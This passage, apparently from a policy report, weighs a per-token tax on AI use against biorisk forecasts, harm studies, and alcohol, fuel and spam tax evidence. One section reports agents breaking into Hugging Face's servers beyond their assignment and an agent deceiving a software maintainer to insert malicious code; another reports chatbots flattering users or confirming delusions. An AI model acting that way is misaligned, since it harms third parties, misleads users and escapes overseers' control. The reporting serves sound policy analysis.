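Defenders use tokens too. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), argues from AISI's results that a system's owner must use more tokens to find its flaws than attackers use to exploit them. If he is right, a volume tax would cost defenders more than attackers. For example, a company that uses 200 million tokens to stay ahead of an attacker who uses 100 million would pay $100 in tax, while the attacker would pay $50. Exempting businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, would spare most of these defenders, but also an attacker who used a company as a front.

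### What experts expect

No experiment can measure the chance of an epidemic, so the main evidence is expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

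The institute then asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the actual results.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
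|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate predictions, although there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory techniques are for a beginner. This is a reason to be cautious about expert estimates of what an untrained plotter could do. The panel was judging novices, however, so the result doesn't show how well experts would predict what a trained scientist with bad intentions could do.

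The same panel put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again; 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without. The median estimate for that scenario was 0.7 per cent.

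A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, while strong results on tests of the models had multiplied it by five in the 2025 study. This is surprising because success in a laboratory is closer to the actual danger than a high test score is. Two differences may explain part of the gap: the studies asked different people, and the second panel had just seen AI help less than they expected.

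The panel didn't expect a repeat of the trial to find such a large effect soon. Its median forecast for the AI group was a success rate of 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' test scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

### From a forecast to an expected loss

Parry and colleagues counted an outbreak as large if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. If the loss is $1 trillion, a 0.3 per cent annual risk means an expected loss of $3 billion a year. The rise to 1.5 per cent in the 2025 study would add $12 billion a year. Dividing that increase by the 10 quadrillion tokens in the worked tax example gives $1.20 per million tokens, close to the average harm of $1 assumed there.

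The panel's estimates varied widely around the medians. Before the trial's results came out, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. The expected loss is $50 million a year at the lower figure and $10 billion at the higher one.

A median is also unaffected by how extreme the highest estimates are. If one forecaster in ten put the risk at 10 per cent, their estimates alone would add a percentage point to the average, but the median would be the same as if they had said 1 per cent. Someone who considers all the forecasters equally credible should use the average to calculate expected harm.

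These forecasts also include accidents, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory, so some of the added risk could come from well-meaning scientists who use AI to do more hazardous work. To that extent, the harm would be less concentrated among malicious users, although it would still come from a small field of research.

The next table shows how concentrated the expected harm is at different levels of extra risk from AI. It assumes that everyday misuse, such as fraud and small break-ins, costs $2 billion a year, and that an epidemic costs $1 trillion. The first row is an arbitrary low case.

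| Extra annual risk of an epidemic due to AI | Where the figure comes from | Expected loss per year | Share of all expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 percentage points | A tenth of the next row | $0.4 billion | 17% |
| 0.4 percentage points | Parry and colleagues, fivefold uplift | $4 billion | 67% |
| 1.2 percentage points | The 2025 study | $12 billion | 86% |

In the middle row, the extra epidemic would happen about once in 250 years, so incident records would almost always include only the $2 billion of everyday misuse. But if the forecasters' estimate is ten times too high, most of the expected harm comes from everyday misuse rather than the epidemic.

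### Multiplying three guesses

A forecast combines everything into one number, while a risk model estimates the parts separately and multiplies them. The simplest version multiplies the number of people who try to cause a disaster with an AI model's help by the extra chance of success the AI gives each of them, and by the damage if one succeeds.

Suppose 100 people try to cause a catastrophe each year, AI gives each an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a success does $1 trillion of damage. AI then adds $1 billion a year in expected harm. All three inputs are guesses chosen for easy arithmetic.

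The laboratory trial can inform only the second input. Suppose a plotter without AI has a 1 in 40,000 chance of success, and AI multiplies it by the trial's 1.42, as if the whole project were one typical task. AI then adds just over 1 in 100,000 to the chance of success, and $1.05 billion to expected harm. At the upper end of the trial's interval, the added harm would be about $4 billion. At the lower end, AI would reduce expected harm by $650 million, because bad advice would make plotters fail more often. The best experiment available therefore does not settle whether mid-2025 models raised or lowered the risk from novices.

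The other inputs are harder to check. If each of the three guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion a year. But all three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Suppose each guess has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth and is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, a standard choice for quantities like these, there is a 90 per cent chance that the total is between $19 million and $54 billion a year.

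The average of that distribution is about $19 billion, although its median is still $1 billion. The worst 5 per cent of possibilities account for 78 per cent of the average. A government that multiplied its three best guesses together would therefore underestimate expected harm by a factor of 19.

The average also depends heavily on how uncertain the guesses are. If each could be off by a factor of 30 instead of ten, the average would rise to about $600 billion, even if the best guesses stayed the same. Part of that figure comes from absurd cases, such as damage larger than the world economy. A careful modeller would cap the damage, but the choice of cap would strongly affect the result.

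This uncertainty makes it very hard to set a tax rate from average harm. Harm of $1 million a year, spread over 10 quadrillion tokens, comes to a hundredth of a cent per million tokens, while harm of $1 trillion comes to $100. Either rate would be too high if plotters respond less to price than other users do.

The gap between what a single plotter pays in tax and the harm they risk depends much less on the guesses. If the extra chance of success were only 1 in a million and the damage only $100 billion, the expected harm of each attempt would still be $100,000. Someone who used as many tokens as the heaviest user in the laboratory trial would pay 70 cents.

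## Incidents and usage studies: harm from ordinary use

The worked tax example assumed that only the plotters did harm. If ordinary use is harmful too, the case for a volume tax gets stronger, because ordinary customers cut back when prices rise even if plotters don't. Two incidents with AI agents in July 2026 are the most dramatic evidence that harm doesn't require a malicious user.

### Agents that went beyond their task

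In the first incident, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. They joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

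Two weeks later, AISI had a smaller incident while running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it warns that several cases came close to succeeding and only human vigilance prevented it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers this attempt the clearest case it has seen of an agent persisting in potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

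| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

### Why these incidents give no rate for ordinary use

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions. It gave them open internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters, a combination that the public can't get. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

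The ten runs are also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that one agent had left behind. This problem is much greater with Hugging Face, where 700 agents shared a message board, so they are closer to one event than to 700.

The proportion of agents that attacked Hugging Face also depends on which agents one counts. The attackers made up 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents that used the message board. They made up 3.5 per cent of all agents if OpenAI started 20,000, and 1.4 per cent if it started 50,000. The main model was an internal one. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

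Anthropic found four security incidents in its own testing and training records, or one in 120 million transcripts. AISI's rate is about ten million times higher. The two counts use different definitions and neither covers customer use, but such a large gap suggests that incidents depend far more on the setting than on any general tendency of agents to misbehave.

METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, including into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

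### What a tax would charge an agent

Longer runs give an agent more chances to do something harmful, so harm from agents probably increases with the number of tokens they use. Suppose one run in 100,000 causes $10,000 of damage, and each run uses 10 million tokens. The expected harm is 10 cents per run, or 1 cent per million tokens. A volume tax at that rate would collect a total equal to the expected harm.

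The tax would still charge the wrong runs. If all the damage comes from the tenth of agents that have open internet access, the tax should be 10 cents per million tokens for those agents and zero for the rest. A company that closed off its agents' internet access would reduce the danger but not its tax. It could lower its tax only by using fewer tokens, for example by dropping a second model that checks the agent's work.

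Investigating an incident can use a lot of tokens. METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits over six days, mostly because the records were too long for people to read without AI. OpenAI provided the credits for free. A 10 per cent surcharge on their value would have been $40,000.

Harm may also grow faster than the number of tokens. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. If 1,000 agents working together can do more than 1,000 times the damage of one, a flat tax per token undercharges the group.

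A tax on sales might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own agents and had no customer to bill. AISI points out that danger can come from agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", where a provider may not sell any tokens. Exempting businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, would also leave many of the companies that give agents access to their systems untaxed.

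### Distorted beliefs in everyday conversations

Other harms require no agent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It used an AI filter to remove irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent, so its counts describe ordinary use.

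Claude then rated the remaining conversations for three dangers: answers that could distort the user's view of reality, users leaving moral judgements to the AI, and users handing it personal decisions. Severe cases were most common on the first scale, which has four levels.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
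| Moderate | Supports questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information |

About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) reached the severe level. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that they were prophets or that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. But the definition also covers fabricated information, so some severe cases may not involve delusions.

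The rating describes a conversation's potential effect on someone. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They included conversations at the moderate level in this search. They think the true rate is higher, because people who come to regret following an AI's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

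Rating errors could make the severe rate too high. When Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level of each other. A moderate conversation that Claude rated as severe would still be within one level, and few such mistakes would be needed to inflate a rate as low as 0.076 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily, or about 28 million a year. If each case did $100 of harm on average, the total would be $2.8 billion a year. This is not far below the $4 billion a year that the forecasters' estimates implied for an AI-assisted epidemic, assuming a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. If the average were $10, the total would be $280 million. Nobody has measured the average. Public-health researchers call a similar pattern the prevention paradox,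 in which many people at low risk together suffer more harm than a few at high risk.

### People in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the shares of weekly users and of messages that show signs of a mental health crisis or unusual attachment to ChatGPT. The table's estimates of the number of people are based on a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, cited by Sharma and colleagues.

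| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one of these signs. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

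OpenAI warns that these signs are hard to measure because they are rare. False alarms can outnumber real cases, as with flags for dangerous requests. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that could change substantially as its methods improve.

Even accurate figures wouldn't show how much harm ChatGPT does. Any group of 800 million people includes many in distress, and some of them may be better off because a chatbot directed them to a helpline. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT.

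The harm also depends heavily on how the model responds. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses by 65 per cent in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80 per cent in conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI was judging its own product by its own standards, but if the estimates are even roughly right, the harm from a million tokens of such conversations can fall by more than half with no change in price.

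### Whether these harms grow with tokens

The number of people in distress depends mainly on how many people use the service. At OpenAI's rates, another 100 million ChatGPT users like the existing ones would mean another 70,000 people showing possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, regardless of how many messages each user sent.

However, conversation length may matter for each person. Most of the patterns of reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues identified worsened as the conversation went on, with users building on each confirmation they received. In one pattern, conversations ran to 30 to 50 exchanges or more. This doesn't prove that length causes harm, because people with strong delusions may want to talk for longer.

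If length does cause harm, a token tax has the advantage of falling disproportionately on long conversations. The model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so the total number of tokens grows much faster than the number of messages. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of five exchanges uses about 7,500 tokens, while one of 50 exchanges uses about 640,000, or 85 times as many. At Cuban's ceiling, the tax would be less than half a cent on the short conversation and 32 cents on the long one.

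But few of the people having these conversations pay by the token. If the provider responded to the tax by tightening usage limits, the limits would cut off the longest conversations first. That could interrupt a growing delusion or leave someone in a crisis without an answer.

Most of the tax would also come from other kinds of use. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations in the study, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If software conversations use ten times as many tokens on average as other conversations, they account for 87 per cent of the tokens and therefore of the tax.

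People may also be reluctant to give up the harmful conversations. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot may care less about its price than someone who uses it to tidy up emails. A weaker response to price would lower the best tax rate, as it does in the case of plotters.

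It is also unclear whether a corrective tax should cover these harms, because the main victim is usually the user. A tax can still help if users don't foresee the harm and so use the service more than they would if they understood it. If they foresee the harm and accept the risk, the usual argument for a corrective tax covers only the harm to others, such as their families.

These conversations show that serious harm can occur without malice, but they are a small part of all use. Even if every severe case did the same amount of harm, a tax on all AI use would fall on the 99.9 per cent of conversations that weren't severe cases as well as the 0.1 per cent that were.

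### Catastrophe by accumulation

A third argument is that a catastrophe could itself grow out of many small harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The "decisive" way, which most writers on the subject have in mind, is a single abrupt event, such as an extremely capable AI escaping human control. In the "accumulative" way, smaller disruptions weaken society over years until it can no longer withstand a shock.

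The argument is that economic, political and military systems are linked, so trouble that an AI system causes in one spreads to others that depend on it. Each disruption leaves less capacity to deal with the next, and eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a chain of failures.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals control networks of hacked household devices, mass surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and governments can't restore order because people have too little trust in their institutions. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

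The main objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to be permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country, but the world economy recovered. Her argument is more convincing in the weaker form she also allows, in which the result is catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

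Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that this complexity is realistic, and that researchers should develop monitoring and computer simulations to find the danger points. Until they do, a government cannot use the theory to calculate a tax rate.

### Small contributions and a single rate

Accumulative risk is nonetheless the best safety argument for a volume tax. Kasirzadeh compares it to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous. Suppose using 10 quadrillion AI tokens a year adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of a collapse that would cost $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, or $1 per million tokens, the same average as in the worked example. But here the harm comes from ordinary customers, who do respond to price, so a tax of $1 per million tokens would achieve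 the full net gain of $1 billion.

A tax can also charge for contributions to risk that are too small to justify a ban. The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become more fragile without any one bank causing the crash. A regulator who forbids only actions with a serious enough chance of disaster would approve each new use of AI, because each adds very little risk.

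In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree with her that this is a serious political difficulty. They think an ideal regulator could overcome it by also counting how this year's AI development makes later development more likely and harder to reverse. At some point the total risk would be high enough to require a ban, though in practice it might be hard to tell when. The same reasoning would raise the tax rate, because the tax on each use would have to cover its effect on future dependence as well as any immediate harm.

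Tokens aren't comparable to greenhouse gases because, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, they don't all do the same damage. Of the dangers in Kasirzadeh's story, job losses probably track token use most closely, since AI that does more work generally uses more tokens. Surveillance depends more on how many people a government can watch and what it may do with the information, and a system like Mali's could monitor millions of people without using any taxable tokens.

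The harm from ordinary use also depends on how much freedom people give AI systems. A model that controls part of a power grid might use fewer tokens in a year than a busy programmer uses in a week. A tax on volume would then discourage the programmer more, even though a failure of the grid model could black out a city.

Kasirzadeh's story also includes a deliberate attack, which makes it hard to say how concentrated the risk is. Suppose such an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and would cost $100 billion in a resilient society but $10 trillion in a fragile one. The expected annual loss is then $1 billion in the resilient society and $100 billion in the fragile one. Stopping the attackers would save the fragile society the whole $100 billion a year, while restoring its resilience would save $99 billion. Nearly all of its expected loss can therefore be attributed either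 to a few malicious queries or to the years of ordinary use that made it fragile.

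## Evidence from taxes on alcohol, vehicles and email

Some drinkers and drivers do far more harm than others, and governments have taxed alcohol and motor fuel for decades without knowing which buyers do the most harm. Economists have measured how well a single tax rate works in both markets. Spam is a third comparison, because computer scientists once hoped to stop it with a small charge on every email.

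### Heavy drinkers and a single rate

Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, studied British households that scanned the barcodes of everything they brought home from the shops. The data exclude pubs and restaurants, which account for about a quarter of alcohol purchases. The economists grouped 11,634 households that bought alcohol in both 2010 and 2011 by how much they bought in 2010, then estimated how each group's purchases responded to prices in 2011.

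Each group in the table buys a fifth of all the ethanol, the pure alcohol in drinks.

| Group | Share of households | Drinks per adult per week | Fall in ethanol bought when all alcohol prices rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest drinkers | 64% | 1.7 | 2.26% |
| Second | 17% | 6.1 | 1.28% |
| Third | 10% | 10.9 | 1.10% |
| Fourth | 6% | 17.9 | 1.21% |
| Heaviest drinkers | 3% | 35.1 | 0.96% |

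When alcohol prices rise, the heaviest drinkers cut their drinking by less than half the percentage that the lightest do. One reason is that they switch more to other drinks. When strong beer becomes more expensive, the heaviest drinkers buy other alcohol to replace nearly 90 per cent of the purchases they give up, while the lightest replace about half. But the heaviest drinkers drink so much more to begin with that each still cuts back by a larger amount. A 1 per cent price rise reduces weekly drinking by about a third of a drink for an adult in the top group and about a twenty-fifth of a drink for one in the bottom group.

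The best tax also depends on how much harm drinkers do to others. Griffith and colleagues started from an official estimate, which implies that alcohol bought in shops costs others £7.25 billion a year, mostly through crime and health care. The top three groups in the table, whom they call heavy drinkers, buy 60 per cent of the ethanol. Nobody knows exactly how much of the harm these households cause, so the economists tried eight assumptions, from 60 per cent, which would mean every drink is equally harmful, to 95 per cent. The best single tax rate is 27p per 10 ml of ethanol under the lowest assumption and 37p under the highest.

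Concentration alone does not change the best rate, as found earlier. The best rate differs between these two cases, even though total harm is the same, because a drinker's harm here rises faster than their consumption. A heavy drinker's last drink does more damage than their average one, and a tax removes those last drinks. For most plots the opposite is likely, because a plotter would give up the least useful questions first.

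### What a better alcohol tax could gain

A government that could set a separate alcohol tax rate for every household would charge each one for exactly the harm its drinking causes. If heavy drinkers cause 80 per cent of the harm, the best single rate falls about £1.36 billion a year short of that ideal. Setting eight rates for different kinds of drink recovers only a tenth of the shortfall.

Most of that improvement comes from a higher rate on strong spirits. Heavy drinkers get more than four times as much ethanol from them as light drinkers do, and most of the alternatives are weaker. Raising the price of weak cider, however, increases the total ethanol heavy drinkers buy, because they switch to something stronger.

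Buying cheap alcohol is another marker of heavy drinking. *Price Floors and Externality Correction* (Griffith, O'Connell and Smith) finds that when a government introduced a minimum price for alcohol, the cheap products that heavy drinkers favour became more expensive, and heavy drinkers cut their purchases sharply.

A token tax could similarly charge more for the AI products that dangerous people prefer, but it would be hard to find an equivalent of strong spirits. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, people who used only the chat service had about the same risk scores as those who used only coding agents or the API. A higher rate on closely monitored models might also have the same effect as a higher price for weak cider, by pushing a plotter towards an open model that nobody monitors.

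Choosing the right thing to tax matters more than the number of rates. In 2011 Britain taxed wine and cider by the litre, whatever their strength. Griffith and colleagues estimate that replacing the British system with the best single rate on ethanol would have gained £1.11 billion a year, and that varying the rate by type of drink would have added only £0.13 billion. A token tax resembles the tax on litres of wine because it is charged on the amount of text a model handles. No meter can measure an answer's potential for harm the way a laboratory measures a drink's alcohol content.

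The biggest difference between alcohol and AI is who pays the tax. If heavy drinkers cause 80 per cent of the harm from alcohol, they still pay 60 per cent of a tax on ethanol, because they cause that harm by drinking a lot. The tax undercharges them, but not by much. In the earlier worked example for AI, the plotters cause all the harm and pay one ten-millionth of the tax.

### Many people at low risk

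Taxing everyone makes more sense if moderate users also cause a large part of the harm. Researchers have found this pattern, known as the prevention paradox, among drinkers in several populations.

Kreitman (1986), in *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox*, found that people who drank more than the recommended safe limits were at high individual risk but accounted for only a minority of the harm. Kreitman calculated that persuading everyone to stay within the limits would do as much good as cutting everyone's drinking to about 70 per cent of its existing level.

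*Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea using a national survey of 4,338 drinkers. Respondents reported whether drinking had caused them any of eight kinds of harm in the past year, including money trouble, fights and accidents. Each kind scored one point if it had happened once and two if more often. In the table, heavy drinking means at least six Irish standard drinks, or three pints of beer, on one occasion.

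| Type of drinker | Share of drinkers | Share of alcohol | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heavy drinking in the past year | 31.0% | 9.4% | 13.9% |
| Heavy drinking less than once a month | 30.6% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Heavy drinking at least monthly | 31.5% | 51.3% | 34.7% |
| Dependent on alcohol | 6.9% | 19.3% | 27.4% |

Dependent drinkers averaged about 4.7 points each, compared with 0.5 for people who never drank heavily. But there were so few dependent drinkers that they accounted for little more than a quarter of the harm.

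Dependent drinkers and people who never drank heavily reported about the same harm per drink, measured as each group's share of harm divided by its share of alcohol. Monthly heavy drinkers reported about half as much. A tax on alcohol volume would fit this pattern of harm fairly well.

That comparison is rough, because the survey measured alcohol over one week and harm over a year. Most of the harms were also to the drinkers themselves, whereas a corrective tax is mainly meant to address harm to others. Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä (2007) note in *Alcohol and the preventive paradox* that critics of this research have objected to its reliance on self-reported drinking.

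The paradox also depends on what researchers count. O'Dwyer and colleagues report that in several earlier studies it weakened or disappeared once researchers accounted for single occasions of heavy drinking. Many people who drink moderately over a year sometimes drink a great deal in one evening, and those evenings cause much of the harm. So the harm can be spread across many people but concentrated in a few evenings. How concentrated AI misuse looks could likewise depend on whether researchers count accounts or sessions.

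### When the paradox fails

Suppose 950 people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident in a year, and another 50 each have a 10 per cent chance. The first group causes 9.5 accidents on average and the second causes 5. If the risk in the second group rises to 20 per cent, that group causes 10 accidents on average, more than the first, and the paradox disappears.

There are 19 low-risk people for each high-risk one, so the paradox fails if a high-risk person's risk is more than 19 times a low-risk person's. In general, it fails when the ratio of high to low risk exceeds the ratio of low-risk to high-risk people. In Ireland, there were about 13 other drinkers for each dependent one, and dependent drinkers reported only about five times as much harm each, so the paradox held.

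For AI, both factors could be very large. If the 100 plots in the worked example come from 100 people among 500 million users, each plotter is outnumbered by 5 million other users. Each plot carries $100 million of expected harm, so ordinary users would cause more harm in total only if they averaged more than $20 each per year. The earlier guess of $2.8 billion a year from conversations that distort people's beliefs is $5.60 per user. Harm from agents and fraud could close the gap, as could a lower estimate of the danger from plots.

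Even if ordinary users caused most of the harm, a general cut in AI use would reduce only the kinds of harm they cause. A moderate drinker who drinks less lowers a small risk of illness, but a translator who uses fewer tokens does nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic, because there was no chance of that translator causing one.

### Dirty cars and a single fuel tax

A petrol tax works well for targeting carbon dioxide, since every litre burned releases about the same amount. It works much less well for smog, because an old car can emit many times as much pollution per mile as a new one.

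*The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2013) measured the problem in California, which requires regular emissions tests for most cars. Each test records the car's mileage and its output of nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Roughly 120 million test records let the economists see how far people had driven between tests and compare this with fuel prices over the same period.

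Owners of the dirtiest cars responded most to fuel prices. When prices rose by 1 per cent, the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides were driven 0.29 per cent fewer miles. The next two quarters were driven 0.16 and 0.06 per cent fewer, and the cleanest quarter 0.04 per cent more. People on low incomes may be more likely to own dirty cars and to feel a price rise. Some households with two cars also seem to switch to the newer one when fuel is expensive. Neither of these explains the whole pattern.

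A single tax rate works best when the most harmful users respond most to it, and the dirtiest cars respond most to fuel prices. Diamond's formula gives more weight to the pollution of cars that respond more, so the best fuel tax is about 50 per cent higher than one based on the average car's pollution. The health benefit of each gallon saved is also about 90 per cent greater than if dirty and clean cars responded alike.

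Even so, Knittel and Sandler estimate that the best uniform tax would have removed only 30 per cent of the economic loss from this pollution between 1998 and 2008, and 25 per cent in the second half of that period. The published version of their paper, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), also puts the share at less than a third.

The low share follows from how unevenly the cars pollute. Knittel and Sandler assume that pollution per mile follows a lognormal distribution, in which most cars are fairly clean and a few are very dirty. If c is the standard deviation of pollution per mile divided by its average, their result can be written as:

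share of the loss removed = 1 ÷ (1 + c²)

The tax removes all of the loss if all cars pollute equally (c = 0), half of it if c is 1, and a tenth if c is 3. In the Californian data, c ranged from roughly 1 to 3, depending on the pollutant. If c were 10 for harm per token, a volume tax would remove about 1 per cent of the loss.

For catastrophic plots, the formula fails for the same reason as the R² method, and both give one ten-millionth for the worked example. The formula still shows that a single tax rate can perform badly at levels of inequality far below those suggested for AI.

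Knittel and Sandler also found that letting each county set its own fuel tax would raise the share of the loss removed by less than 5 percentage points. Scrapping the dirtiest tenth of cars would reduce the remaining loss by 14 points, and varying the tax by type of car, especially by age, would help most. Setting a different token tax in each country might likewise achieve little if users within each country differ as much as users worldwide. Larger gains would have to come from targeting some feature of the use that is easy to check and closely related to danger, as a car's age is to its pollution.

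Plotters probably wouldn't respond to price in the same way, because tokens are a tiny expense for them. The dating fraud is more like a polluting car, because its token bill grows with every victim.

### Cars that last longer

Fuel-economy rules also ignore how far each model travels before its owners scrap it. Jacobsen and colleagues used lifetime mileage for a large sample of cars and found that models with the same rating differ widely in their expected carbon dioxide emissions. This is why the rules achieve only about a quarter to a third of the possible gain.

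Other imperfect policies do much better. When the American government changed its fuel-economy test, Jacobsen and colleagues could compare the old ratings with the more accurate new ones. A policy based on the old ratings would have achieved 95 per cent of the gain from one based on the new ratings. They also found that a policy on electric appliances would lose little of its benefit by ignoring location, even though appliances cause more pollution in some regions than in others because the power stations differ.

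The old ratings did little damage because their errors were small compared with the real differences between cars. Ignoring lifetime mileage does far more damage, because mileage determines a large part of a car's emissions. Modest differences in how two models split the same English text into tokens may matter no more for a token tax than the old ratings' errors did for cars. But the tax also ignores who is asking and what the answer lets them do, and these determine nearly all of the harm when the query concerns a weapon.

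### A charge on every email

Spammers need huge volume and earn almost nothing per message, so a small charge on each email ought to hurt them far more than anyone else. In 1992, the computer scientists Dwork and Naor proposed a similar measure that would require computing time for each email instead of money.

In the best-known version, hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with a random number, then runs the result through a function that scrambles it. It keeps changing the random number until the output begins with a required number of zeros. This can take thousands or millions of attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with one. Someone who sends a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer would run out of computing time.

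Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day, including purchase, electricity and internet connection. To earn a reasonable wage as well, a spammer with 100 machines needed about $2 a day from each. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, each machine had to send 40,000 messages a day.

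But a charge would make spam scarcer, and advertisers could afford to pay more for it. About 3 in every 100,000 messages led to a sale. At 0.1 cents per message, a price spammers had previously charged, each sale would cost the advertiser $33. That would still be worthwhile for someone selling mortgage leads at $50 each, or fake medicine that cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95. To make spam unprofitable at this higher price, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

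Spammers could also avoid the cost by using other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines. Reducing spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email would then require a limit of 250 messages per machine per day.

Both limits were above the average of about 60 legitimate messages a day per computer. But the number varies a lot between computers, so Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

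| | Spammers buy their own machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per machine per day | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time to solve each puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with the average sender, for an ordinary computer | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers who would exceed it over a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who would exceed it in a busy hour | 5% | 13% |

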